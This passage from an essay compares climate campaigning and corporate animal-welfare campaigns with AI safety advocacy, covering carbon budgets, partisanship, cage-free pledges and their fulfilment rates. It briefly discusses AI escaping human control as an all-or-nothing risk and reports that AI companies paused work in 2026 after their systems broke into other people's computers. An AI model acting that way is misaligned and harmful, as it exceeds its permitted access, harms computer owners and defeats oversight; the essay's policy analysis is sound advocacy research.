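| 2018–19 | School pupils go on strike | Millions of people join marches in September 2019 |
| 2022 | The US passes the Inflation Reduction Act | Hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy |
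| 2025 | Congress repeals part of the Act | Tax credits for electric cars end, and those for wind and solar power end early |

The climate convention took four years, one year less than the landmine treaty, but it was easy to sign because it didn't limit anyone's emissions. The United States took thirty-four years to pass a climate law as large as the Inflation Reduction Act, about as long as the time between the Mont Pelerin Society's founding and Thatcher's election.

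Second Thoughts argues that decades of campaigning made a law of that size possible. Many of the law's better provisions came from organisations that had spent years getting to know politicians and their staff but had worked out many of the specific policies only recently. If that is right, a movement can usefully build organisations before it knows exactly what to ask for. But three years after the Act passed, a new Congress undid part of it.

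The movement also had many more crises to exploit than the neoliberals, but it gained little from them. *Notes from the other existential risk* lists Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the Pakistani floods of 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026 as crises that have not led to change in proportion to the problem.

Atmospheric carbon dioxide rose from 356 parts per million in 1992 to 427 in 2025, according to National Herald's *Earth accumulating heat at accelerating rate* (2026). The World Meteorological Organization found that 2024 was 1.55°C warmer than pre-industrial times and 2025 was 1.43°C warmer, according to News.at's *Erderwärmung 2026 erneut dicht an 1,5-Grad* (2026). One hot year doesn't breach the Paris target, which refers to an average over decades. WRI's *UNEP Report Warns World is Soon to Exceed 1.5°C* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expects warming to cross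 1.5°C within the next few years.

Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, according to UNEP's latest projections, reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Warming would reach 2.6°C if countries also kept their pledges, or about 2.1°C if they met their net-zero targets too. In the best case UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around 2050 and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but existing pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%.

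### Carbon budgets

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen level. Scientists can calculate one because warming depends mainly on the total emitted over time.

In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, estimated that 150 billion tonnes remained in the budget for 1.5°C. It expected emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, according to *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). Dividing the first number by the second gives the time left at the current rate:

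150 ÷ 43.3 ≈ 3.5 years

If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, they would average half their starting level, so the budget would last twice as long, or about 6.9 years. The table shows how this plan changes if emissions first stay at 43.3 billion tonnes for a while.

| Delay before the decline begins | Budget left (billion tonnes) | Time to reach zero from then | Cut needed each year, as a share of today's emissions |
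|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 6.9 years | 14% |
| 1 year | 107 | 4.9 years | 20% |
| 2 years | 63 | 2.9 years | 34% |
| 3 years | 20 | 0.9 years | Over 100% |

Each year of delay shortens the time available for the decline by two years, because a year at the full rate uses as much of the budget as two years at half the rate. Even in the first row, the world would have to stop emitting carbon dioxide by about 2034, which is why UNEP has given up on staying below 1.5°C and talks about returning to that level.

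The budget is only an estimate. A year earlier, the Global Carbon Project had put it at 170 billion tonnes, according to Technology Networks' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025). A year's emissions would have reduced that to about 127 billion tonnes, so the researchers must also have revised the budget upwards by more than 20 billion.

More importantly, a year of emissions adds roughly as much warming after the carbon budget for 1.5°C runs out as it did before. UNEP calculates that every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming, so one year adds about 0.02°C. A campaigner who fails to stop emissions in time for the target therefore has just as much reason to keep trying afterwards.

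### What brought the projections down

Current policies now lead to 2.8°C of warming, which is 0.2°C to 1.2°C below earlier projections, depending on which one is used. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the world was heading for around 4°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, while Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* gives an earlier projection of 3°C to 3.5°C. Part of the improvement comes from better estimation methods. UNEP's figure for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, and PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that drop to new methods.

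The evidence is best for national policies, because researchers can estimate what emissions would have been without them. UNEP analysed more than 220 such evaluations. Electricity-sector policies cut emissions by 9% on average, and carbon taxes and emissions trading were associated with reductions of 5% to 13%. Results varied widely by policy design and place, so these averages don't reliably predict the effect of any one law.

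There is also good evidence that clean technology has kept emissions down. Since 2015, solar capacity has grown seven times faster than UNEP's scenarios projected. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, equal to about a quarter of what the world emitted. GreentechLead's *Global CO2 Emissions Reach 38.4 bn Tonnes in 2025* gives a smaller figure, about 7% of fossil fuel use, for the solar, wind and nuclear power, electric vehicles and heat pumps added since 2019. Emissions from fossil fuels and industry still rose by 0.7% in 2025 by Deng and colleagues' figures, so clean energy has slowed their growth but not reversed it.

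Batteries helped China through an oil shortage in 2026. *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that the country used 16% less oil for transport in the second quarter, after a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz disrupted supplies. Electric vehicles and public transport played an important part. China's total carbon dioxide emissions fell by 1%, even though its coal-fired power stations produced more electricity.

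Credit for cheap technology is harder to assign. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, and governments subsidised them for many years before they could compete with coal, so some of technology's apparent effect is a delayed effect of policy. China refused binding targets for years and helped wreck the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels, which suggests that a country can obstruct a treaty and still do a great deal to advance the treaty's goals.

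The evidence for treaties is weaker. UNEP claims that the Paris Agreement played a key role in lowering the projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). This is plausible, since governments might have passed weaker laws without targets to meet, but solar power was also getting cheaper during those years, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement. UNEP also expects the American withdrawal from Paris and Trump's domestic energy policies to add about 0.1°C, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The domestic policies presumably account for most of that.

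Protest has the weakest evidence of the four. The campaigner's account in *Notes from the other existential risk* is that politics began to shift, to a degree, once the movement grew beyond scientists and took in school strikes, divestment campaigns and a lawsuit by elderly Swiss women. That is one participant's impression. Protests may have helped some of the effective national policies to pass, in which case the 220 evaluations measure part of their effect without showing it. (Experiments on how protest changes opinion come later, in the discussion of mass movements.)

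### What "twelve years" meant

The most famous climate deadline, "twelve years", came from an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, published in October 2018. The IPCC estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate, and twelve years was the early end of that range. The IPCC also calculated that countries would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 to have a good chance of staying near 1.5°C.

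According to the University of Oxford's *Twelve years to climate disaster?*, the public learned of the report through news stories saying the world had only twelve years to limit a climate catastrophe. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and a lead author of the report, objected in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (Allen, 2019). He supported the school strikes but thought the slogan left it unclear whether chaos would start after twelve years or people had twelve years to prevent it, and he considered both versions misleading. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) quotes him as saying, "Please stop saying something globally bad is going to happen in 2030."

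Twelve years looks like quite a good forecast of when warming would reach 1.5°C, since UNEP now expects it at about that time. People were wrong about what would happen after that. In UCLA's *Daniel Swain in InsideClimate News*, climate scientist Daniel Swain said no scientist claims there is a "magical threshold" that decides whether the climate stays habitable. He said the 2030 target is still useful because it shows how much the next decade matters.

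Critics feared that the deadline would do more harm than good. Future Earth describes an argument from *Scientific American* that the deadline frightens people into feeling powerless, and that sceptics will use it against the science if 2030 arrives without a disaster. Countdowns also tend to get shorter when people repeat them. Hayes (2021), in *The climate emergency*, quotes the headline "12 years to save the planet? Make that 18 months." When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. UNEP had the same difficulty in September 2026 with its report on overshooting the target. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticised the report for saying too little about solutions.

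*Notes from the other existential risk* points out that the temperature targets also helped by focusing people's attention and giving advocates a standard to hold governments to. The slogan may have helped the school strikes spread, but it didn't start them, since Greta Thunberg began hers in August 2018, two months before the IPCC report.

All of this is the judgement of scientists and campaigners, which is much weaker evidence than an experiment that showed people different messages and measured what they did. The evidence about trust is somewhat better. In *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, from the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger takes research by van der Bles and colleagues (2020) to show that experts can tell the public how uncertain their numbers are without losing trust. If so, campaigners would lose little trust by saying "between 2030 and 2052"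 instead of "twelve years".

A deadline can also pass without most people noticing. In 2017, "Three years to safeguard our climate", an essay in *Nature* by seven prominent figures in climate policy, warned that the Paris goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. When the three years ended, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what should happen next. Energy-related emissions reached a record in 2025, according to IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), and UNEP has now declared that the chance of staying close to 1.5°C is lost. The warning was largely right about that goal, but in the summer of 2020 people could easily have thought that nothing had happened.

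People can misread AI forecasts in much the same way. The year 2027 is especially easy to misread, as "2030" is in Toby Ord's example, because it appears in the title of a well-known scenario. If 2028 begins without superintelligence, opponents can say that the warnings were false, although the forecasters gave only probabilities. If outsiders lose their influence in 2027, that deadline could pass with as little notice as the one in the *Nature* essay.

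### How American environmentalism lost the Republicans

Environmentalism had support from both American parties in the 1980s and is now one of the most partisan issues in the country. Heninger thinks this was avoidable. Heninger blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than environmentalists, but focuses on what environmentalists could have done differently because other movements can learn from that.

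Environmentalists' biggest mistake was to ally with rising Democrats, above all Al Gore, without seeking similar allies among rising Republicans. They and their allies then lost two important fights. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the BTU tax, which applied to energy in general instead of greenhouse gases and exempted favoured industries. In 1997 American negotiators agreed to the Kyoto Protocol even though the Senate had voted unanimously against a treaty on such terms. Heninger thinks that unpopular, badly designed proposals made it easier for politicians to campaign against environmentalism.

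The partisan division still wasn't complete in 1995. Republicans had won the House partly by opposing the BTU tax, but only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism, and environmentalists might still have found allies at the others. In 2006 Gore could have made his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* less divisive by working with a Republican who supported climate policy, such as John McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger. Heninger suspects that some environmentalists thought the issue was already partisan by then and they had nothing more to lose. The partisan divide later became much worse.

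Heninger's main advice to AI activists is to build relationships in both parties, including with congressional staff and analysts at conservative and liberal think tanks, and to keep doing so after one party starts to turn away. They should avoid taking positions on unrelated issues, because fewer people will agree with them about both AI and abortion than about AI alone. Local campaigns can help, since local politics is less partisan and produces more unusual alliances. They should also keep factual claims separate from policy demands, so that disliking a proposed law doesn't give someone a reason to reject the evidence.

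The Inflation Reduction Act supports the warning. It passed without any Republican votes, and Republicans cut it back soon after they regained power. But if the climate movement had insisted on Republican votes in 2022, it would probably have got no law, and some of the money had already gone into projects before the cuts. For someone with short timelines, a law that lasts three years before the next government repeals it could cover most of the time that matters.

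Heninger acknowledges the risk of drawing too much from one movement. American politics became more partisan on many subjects during these decades, so better choices by environmentalists might not have changed much. Heninger replies that environmentalism stayed bipartisan in some European and East Asian democracies. This shows that environmentalism doesn't have to be partisan, but American campaigners still may not have been able to avoid the trend in their own country.

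AI safety felt to Heninger like environmentalism in the 1960s or the climate issue in the 1980s, with a young movement and a public that hadn't made up its mind. The early 1990s may be a better comparison now. Many Republicans already associate AI safety with Biden, but activists can still work with some Republicans in Congress.

### Does a tenth of a degree have an equivalent in AI?

According to Dawn, 2°C of warming would expose more than twice the share of people to extreme heat that 1.5°C would, and would destroy 99% of coral reefs instead of at least 70%. A movement that misses the 1.5°C target but limits warming to 1.8°C instead of 2.8°C has still prevented a great deal of harm.

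Second Thoughts argues that most AI risks grow gradually in a similar way, because each increase in capability may bring somewhat more spam, crime or unemployment. The major exception is the point at which AI could escape human control. Nobody knows where that point is, and if AI did take over permanently, a good law passed the following year would come too late to help.

Partial precautions still help against an all-or-nothing disaster, though. If there is a 2% chance each year that humanity loses control of AI, the total chance over ten years is about 18%. A law that halves the yearly risk to 1% reduces the total to just under 10%, so it does about half as much good as a law that removes the risk completely. Until the disaster happens, each percentage point of risk removed counts as progress, just as each tenth of a degree of warming avoided does.

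This reasoning works if the risk comes from many separate possible accidents. It works less well if every safeguard fails once AI becomes capable enough to defeat it, because a partial safeguard would then only postpone the disaster. The delay would still help if people used it to find something better. The value of partial success therefore depends on which description is closer to the truth, and we can't learn that from the climate record.

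Climate campaigners were slow to prepare for partial failure. In 1992 Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness", and he didn't accept the need for adaptation until about 2008. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that people in AI safety may be similarly neglecting adaptation. It quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also prepare to limit the damage. Better cyber defences and help for people who lose their jobs would be useful even if campaigners failed to prevent cyberattacks and job losses in time, but they would do little against a permanent takeover.

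Climate campaigners also have an agreed measure, global temperature, and AI risk has no equivalent. But people can still misread good measurements. The gap between countries' pledges and their policies appeared to narrow in 2026, mainly because UNEP had stopped counting the American pledge after the United States left the Paris Agreement. AI safety campaigners who relied on a much vaguer measure, such as the number of companies with a safety policy, could easily mistake a change in counting for progress.

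AI should be an easier problem than climate change in one respect, because only a few companies train the most capable models. The causes of climate change run through the whole economy, from power stations and cement works to rice fields and cattle. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions and 124 increased them, according to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026). According to Second Thoughts, AI safety measures will probably cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions of dollars it takes to replace the world's energy system.

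AI companies have a stronger case for continuing than oil companies ever had, because they can promise benefits such as a cure for cancer. Clean power also became cheaper than coal in many places, so people who didn't care about the climate switched to save money. Second Thoughts argues that safe AI is unlikely to gain a similar commercial advantage over unsafe AI. Customers will pay for an assistant that follows instructions, which gives companies some reason to invest in control, but customers can't easily tell whether a reliable product has a small chance of causing a catastrophe. If the market won't reward companies for preventing that, governments or campaigners will have to make them do it, and campaigners can at least start with a short list of companies.

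## How quickly have campaigns against companies worked?

Campaigners have often won a promise from a company within months, but companies have usually taken six years or more to keep such promises, and many haven't kept them. The best-documented example is the campaign to stop food companies buying eggs from caged hens. In 2015 and 2016, all of the largest American grocers and most of the largest fast food chains agreed to stop. A decade later, more than half of American hens were still in cages.

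### How a campaign works

A corporate pressure campaign is an organised effort to make a company change a practice by threatening its reputation, sales, staff or investors. Campaigners start by looking for an industry in which a few companies do much of the buying, because persuading one of them can affect many purchases. The four largest companies' share of American food retail rose from 13% in 1990 to 33%, according to Open Philanthropy's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025), which summarises a history the funder commissioned from Shane Hamilton of the University of York. Fortune (2015) reported that the average American would eat about 258 eggs that year, while Aramark, a catering company, would buy 230 million. Persuading Aramark would therefore affect about as many eggs as persuading 890,000 people.

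Campaigners then pick a brand the public knows. Few shoppers could name an egg farm, so a farm has little reputation to lose, but a supermarket advertises to the same people who might see a video of its suppliers' hens.

The demand should be simple enough for outsiders to check. Before 2015, American animal groups asked companies for several different things. According to Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?*, most of the big groups then agreed to concentrate on cages, which made the campaigns stronger and gave each company one clear request.

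Talks usually come before protests. In September 2016, Aaron Ross of The Humane League, an American animal charity, met executives of the French retailer Carrefour on behalf of the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups. Ross said that refusing would bring protesters in chicken costumes to their offices and shops, hostile advertisements, and a campaign to make people associate Carrefour with cruelty. They couldn't agree on a deadline that day, but Carrefour gave in within a few months, and the other leading French retailers followed in the months after that. Open Philanthropy reports that the coalition has won the overwhelming majority of its commitments by negotiation alone. But these talks depend on the threat of a campaign, which companies believe because they have seen what happened to others.

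If a company still refuses, campaigners escalate. They have organised petitions and street protests, bought advertisements around head offices, and asked Brad Pitt and Ryan Gosling to write letters. They have also bought shares so they could propose resolutions. Such proposals often get only about 10% of the vote, according to Faunalytics' *The Strategic Potential Of Shareholder Activism For Advancing Animal Welfare*, but they can embarrass managers even when they fail.

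Campaigners can also press a secondary target, meaning a customer, supplier, investor or partner of the company they want to change. American students did this by campaigning for cage-free eggs at their universities, which were customers of caterers such as Aramark. Experienced campaigners describe secondary targeting as one of the most dependable ways to get a stubborn company to change in *Tactics In Practice*, Faunalytics' review of the evidence on corporate campaigns.

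Groups often divide the work, with some threatening the company and others helping it find suppliers. It isn't clear how aggressive the groups making threats should be. Animal Charity Evaluators finds the evidence comparing radical and moderate nonviolent tactics inconclusive.

When a company gives in, campaigners ask for a public commitment with a date and use it to press the company's competitors. The American groups went through the food industry one sector at a time, starting with caterers, then fast food chains, manufacturers and grocers, so that each company could see its closest rivals agreeing. Campaigners then have to monitor the promises, usually by tracking the fulfilment rate, which is the share of public commitments that companies have carried out by the due date.

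### Ten years of preparation and two years of pledges

Activists had spent fifteen years sending undercover investigators into egg farms before the wave of pledges in 2015, so the pledges were less sudden than they look. Around 2005, American animal groups became more concerned with farm animals and slowly began asking companies and universities to give up caged eggs. In 2008 they won a ballot measure in California that effectively banned the standard cages, and in 2010 the state extended the ban to the sale of eggs.

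Animal welfare groups then lost about three years to a failed deal with the egg industry. In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States stopped its ballot campaigns in return for the industry's support for a federal law requiring larger cages. The pork and beef industries lobbied against the bill, Congress did not pass it, and the deal collapsed in 2014. The groups went back to pressing companies.

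*Cause Area Report* (Capriati, 2018), written for the charity Founders Pledge, lists the pledges that followed. Sodexo, another caterer, agreed in February 2015 and Aramark in April. McDonald's agreed in September, Starbucks in October, Taco Bell in November, Costco in December and Walmart in April 2016. More than 200 companies eventually made pledges in this wave, covering about 70% of the country's non-organic hens, compared with less than 5% for earlier pledges.

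Money seems to have mattered less than this preparation. Open Philanthropy gave the main American groups $3 million, but the grants came at the start of 2016, after McDonald's had agreed. Open Philanthropy's *Initial Grants to Support Corporate Cage-free Reforms* states that the aim was to speed up a transition away from caged eggs. The funder later acknowledged that much or all of the success may have been inevitable once the early companies had signed. By that point the campaigners had known the decision-makers at large food companies for years, and California's law had just come into force.

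The campaign took ten years if counted from 2005, or less than two if counted from late 2014. A new campaign on a new subject would probably take closer to ten years, though it might avoid the detour through Congress. A campaign that can reuse existing groups, contacts and threats may be much faster. Carrefour's agreement took only months, partly because L214, a respected French animal group, already had a relationship with the company, and because Ross could point to what had happened in the United States.

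The campaign has since spread to most of the world. Over 3,400 companies had cage-free commitments by August 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's summary of Hamilton's study. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) gives a figure of over 2,700 two months earlier, so the total depends heavily on how companies are counted.

### How many promises did companies keep?

The share of American hens living outside cages rose from 10% to 46%, and the European share from 42% to 64%. The Humane League (2024) puts the American share at 10.5% in 2014, so the increase took about a decade. Bollard and Buckland estimate that the United States, Europe and Britain had 150 million fewer caged hens in 2025 than ten years before, although people were eating more eggs. But for companies to meet all their 2025 commitments, about 75% of American hens needed to be cage-free.

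The fulfilment rate looked excellent until the main deadline arrived.

| Commitments | Date of count | Share fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2023 | April 2024 | 89% |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2024 | July 2025 | 92% |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2025 | February 2026 | 64% |
| Better Chicken Commitment, due by 2025 | February 2026 | 6% |

Even 64% overstates how well companies met their 2025 deadlines, because it includes all the earlier commitments. If about 1,400 commitments were due by the end of 2024 and another 1,100 in 2025, then a 93% rate for the first group means about 1,300 fulfilled, and a 64% rate overall means 1,600. That leaves about 300 of the 1,100 due in 2025, or a little over a quarter. The 1,400 is a guess based on the published counts, but any plausible number gives a similar result.

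This is a reason to be cautious about judging a campaign by its early results. The companies that chose early deadlines were probably the keenest or had the easiest job, and many of the others chose the latest date that campaigners would accept. A warning also came in September 2025, when Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* found that companies were reporting no progress on 58% of the commitments due that December.

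Walmart blamed its customers and suppliers, and Target blamed high prices. Bollard and Buckland, who worked for the campaign's main funder, have a good reply to Target. Cage-free eggs cost American farmers only 19 cents more per dozen to produce than caged eggs, but at a Target in Chicago, the cheapest cage-free dozen cost $1.70 more than the cheapest caged dozen. In neighbouring Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99, the same price as caged ones in Chicago. So the supermarkets could have sold cage-free eggs for much less.

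Farmers have a better excuse for delay, because they rarely have spare space in their barns and must build new barns or convert old ones to keep more cage-free hens. The economic model in *Farm animal welfare and producer profitability* predicts that egg producers' profits will fall as retailers switch to cage-free eggs, if nothing else changes. A farmer who expects that has little reason to build before a retailer places a firm order.

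Campaigners can go back to a company that breaks its promise, but they may not recover the lost time. The supermarket group Ahold Delhaize postponed its 2025 cage-free deadline by seven years. Faunalytics counts the campaign that followed as a success because the company recommitted to going cage-free by 2032, although that was no earlier than the postponed deadline.

### Why the Better Chicken Commitment did so much worse

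The Better Chicken Commitment, which started in 2016, covers chickens raised for meat. It requires companies to give the birds more space and better housing, use slower-growing breeds, slaughter the birds more humanely, and let a third party check all of this. Faunalytics gives several reasons for the 6% rate, including that the campaign is new and requires several separate changes. British companies have made progress on space and living conditions, but they resist the slower-growing breeds, which cost more to raise.

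Cheating is also harder to detect. Anyone who visits a barn can see whether there are cages, but few people can recognise a slow-growing chicken. As of February 2026, 76% of the companies with commitments due by 2025 hadn't publicly reported their progress.

Results also varied greatly by location. Companies had fulfilled 35% of these commitments in Europe and 1% in North America. In the Netherlands, the whole chicken industry now meets a standard stricter than the Better Chicken Commitment. *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023) cites research that traces this to 2012, when several large Dutch retailers decided to stop selling conventional chicken. A complicated demand can therefore succeed if the main buyers move together and their suppliers cooperate.

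### Did the campaigns cause the change?

The case for crediting the campaigners rests mostly on timing. In August 2015, Costco's chief executive said the company wasn't prepared to give a date for going cage-free. The Humane Society released footage from one of Costco's suppliers, a shareholder demanded reports on animal welfare, and campaigners set up a website with a button for calling the company. In December, Costco committed to going cage-free. Several other companies announced their commitments in joint press releases with the groups that had pressured them, which suggests that the companies and groups had negotiated the terms.

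Capriati also looked at what happened when the pressure stopped. Burger King made a cage-free pledge in 2012, while most animal groups were campaigning about pigs, and no other major company followed until campaigners returned to eggs. When McDonald's made its pledge in 2015, campaigns were under way and its rivals followed within months, so companies don't seem to copy each other's pledges automatically.

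This is good evidence that campaigns affect when companies make promises, but weaker evidence about how much difference the campaigns make, since California's law and changing tastes could also have influenced the companies. Capriati estimated that The Humane League's work brought policies forward by at most a year and a half. Open Philanthropy estimated five years for corporate campaigns in general, and considered that conservative. The two estimates are less independent than they look, because Capriati relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's accounts and the only outside referee available was the officer who made its grants.

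Case studies also tend to be about successes, and nobody can calculate how often campaigns work without data on the failures. Faunalytics suggests a shared database recording which companies campaigners approached, when, with what tactics, and what the companies then did. Researchers could use it to compare companies that faced a campaign with similar companies that didn't.

Mendez and Peacock tried to measure the effect on hens directly. They collected figures from 44 countries for 2006 to 2018 and tested whether the share of cage-free hens rose faster in a country after more companies there made commitments. Their model controlled for bird flu, laws against cages, and lasting differences between countries. They also tested whether companies made commitments because cage-free eggs had become easier to buy, and found no sign of this.

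Each additional commitment raised the cage-free share of a country's hens by an average of 0.035 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06). Canadian companies made sixteen new commitments in 2017, which by this estimate would move 0.56% of the country's hens, or about 147,000 birds, to cage-free housing.

Nearly 500 companies operating in the United States had made commitments by 2022. At 0.035 percentage points each, these would explain about 17 of the 36 points by which the American cage-free share rose, with a confidence interval of 5 to 30 points. This is only a rough check, because it applies an average from 44 countries to one country with unusually large companies. It suggests that the commitments mattered but probably weren't the only cause.

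Mendez and Peacock have only moderate confidence in their result, and they disclose that their organisations had a relationship with The Humane League. Their figures also stop in 2018, seven years before the deadline that many companies missed.

### Ozone, timber and football boots

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in spray cans and refrigerators. Their phase-out took longer to begin than the cage-free pledges but went much further. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Consumers began avoiding spray cans, and the large manufacturer Johnson Wax stopped using CFC propellants in 1975. By 1978 the American government had banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols.

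Refrigeration took much longer. Companies could already fill spray cans with other gases or use a pump, but they had no ready replacement for CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for one when the threat of further regulation faded around 1980. It resumed the search after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs, and the next year DuPont promised to stop making them. Governments later tightened the treaty, and rich countries had largely stopped producing CFCs by 1996.

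It took four years to remove CFCs from American spray cans, thirteen to get a treaty and twenty-two to end most production in rich countries. The few companies that made CFCs could expect to sell the replacements, so they had less reason to fight a ban once substitutes were nearly available. Although governments, rather than campaigners, did most of this work, the case shows how much the pace depends on whether a company has something else to sell.

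Rainforest Action Network's campaign against Home Depot was closer to the cage-free model. The environmental group wanted Home Depot, an American retailer that was then the world's largest seller of timber, to stop selling wood from old-growth forests. It organised protests at shops for about two years, and in August 1999 Home Depot promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002. Its main rival, Lowe's, adopted a similar policy in 2000.

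Campaigners took four years to stop sportswear companies using kangaroo leather in football boots. Center for Humane Economy's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that the last global holdouts, including Adidas, agreed to stop in 2025. This is the campaigners' own account, but it fits the usual pattern because sports brands have reputations to protect and can make boots from other materials.

### What makes companies concede

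The sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule have studied these questions with larger samples. In a 2007 paper, they compared the share prices of American companies that faced protests between 1962 and 1990 with the prices expected from the market's overall movements. Protests were associated with falls of roughly 0.4% to 1%, or $40 million to $100 million for a company worth $10 billion.

The falls were larger when newspapers gave a protest more coverage and when it concerned workers or consumers. They were smaller when the company had already received a lot of press coverage, perhaps because investors had other information to go on. It is hard to separate the effect of a protest from that of any bad news that provoked it, so these figures may overstate the damage done by the protest itself.

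King studied boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005 and found that only a minority ended in a concession. Boycotts were more likely to succeed when they got more media attention and when the company's reputation had already been declining. This suggests that a boycott works mainly as publicity, and that a company can concede before it has lost many customers. Campaigners would probably do better to target a company that has had bad press recently, even if a rival behaves slightly worse.

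A company can also respond to bad publicity with good publicity. Mary-Hunter McDonnell and King found that companies facing boycotts tended to announce more good works, which may be unrelated to the demand. With Soule, they later followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009. Companies that activists had repeatedly targeted adopted defensive measures such as social responsibility reports and board committees, which made them more receptive to later demands. Carrefour's relations with the Open Wing Alliance developed similarly, and the company eventually approached the coalition, unprompted, about switching to cage-free quail eggs.

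Research on other industries gives less reason to expect companies to keep their commitments. Mendez and Peacock's review of earlier work found that corporate promises to stop deforestation either reduced it slightly or had no significant effect. Codes of conduct for suppliers, which many clothing companies adopted after the sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, generally improved workers' rights slightly.

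### How long it takes, and what makes it faster

| Case | From first pressure to promise | From promise to delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Costco, cage-free eggs | About half a year (2015) | Under ten years |
| American cage-free campaign as a whole | About ten years (2005 to 2015) | Incomplete after ten years |
| Home Depot, endangered forests | About two years (1997 to 1999) | Three years allowed |
| Kangaroo leather | Four years for the last companies (to 2025) | Too early to tell |
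| CFCs in American spray cans | One year for the first large company (1974 to 1975) | Three years to a national ban (1975 to 1978) |
| CFCs in general | Thirteen years to a treaty (1974 to 1987) | Nine more years in rich countries (1996) |

A campaign against a single company with a well-known brand typically wins a promise within a few months to four years. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores took an average of 6.57 years to fulfil their cage-free commitments, according to figures from The Humane League that Faunalytics reports. That average can only include companies that have finished, so it will rise as slower companies finish. Most of the chains had given themselves ten years, according to The Humane League's *The 2025 Eggsposé* (2025).

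Animal Charity Evaluators expects campaigns to work better when a few retailers control much of the market and compete on reputation, when their suppliers are too scattered to resist together, and when the public already cares about the issue but isn't tired of it. It warns that some of these conditions rest on theory and expert opinion. India has almost the opposite conditions, because many eggs there reach customers through street vendors and no single buyer is large enough to change the industry.

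Those conditions mostly determine how quickly a company will promise something, while the speed of delivery depends more on what it has to build or replace. Spray can manufacturers could change the gas in a can within a year or so, but egg farmers needed new barns, and refrigerator manufacturers needed a chemical that nobody had yet produced at scale. A company that only has to stop doing something, or let an inspector in, could in principle comply within weeks, so these would be the natural demands to make of AI developers if the deadline is near.

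Enforcement also affects whether companies keep their promises on time. Companies made their cage-free promises voluntarily, and many set a new deadline when the first one arrived. Walmart, Kroger and Target had all reached at least 25% cage-free eggs by 2025, but Bollard and Buckland think this may be mainly because seven states had banned them from selling any other kind. But in 2025 Arizona's governor delayed the state's ban by seven years, which is longer than most of the restaurants that kept their promises had needed to do so.

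## Would such campaigns work on AI developers?

Campaigners could probably get AI developers to publish more about their safety tests and let in outside inspectors. They have little chance of making one company stop training more capable models while its rivals carry on. Since 2025, campaigners have tried protests, hunger strikes, watchdog reports and a consumer boycott, with few clear results. AI companies paused some of their work in August and September 2026, but mainly because their own systems had broken into other people's computers.

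### Can outsiders check the demand?

*Corporate campaigns work: a key learning for AI Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI safety advocates should learn from the campaigns that changed the food industry. A commenter objected that demands about AI are too vague to hold a company to. A hen is either in a cage or not, whereas a company can claim to develop AI responsibly whatever it does.

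This is a fair criticism of many demands, but some are much easier to check than others.

| Demand | How an outsider could check | What it would cost the company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report on a model's release day | Look at the date on the report | Staff time, and sometimes a later release |
| Give a named outside evaluator permanent access | Ask the evaluator | Some secrecy |
| Hold back a model above a danger threshold until safeguards are ready | Hard, because the company usually does the testing | Possibly months of sales |
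| Stop training more capable models | Very hard without inspectors or monitoring of data centres | Its future products |
| Promise to pause if every rival does too | Easy for the promise, impossible for the pause until rivals agree | Nothing yet |

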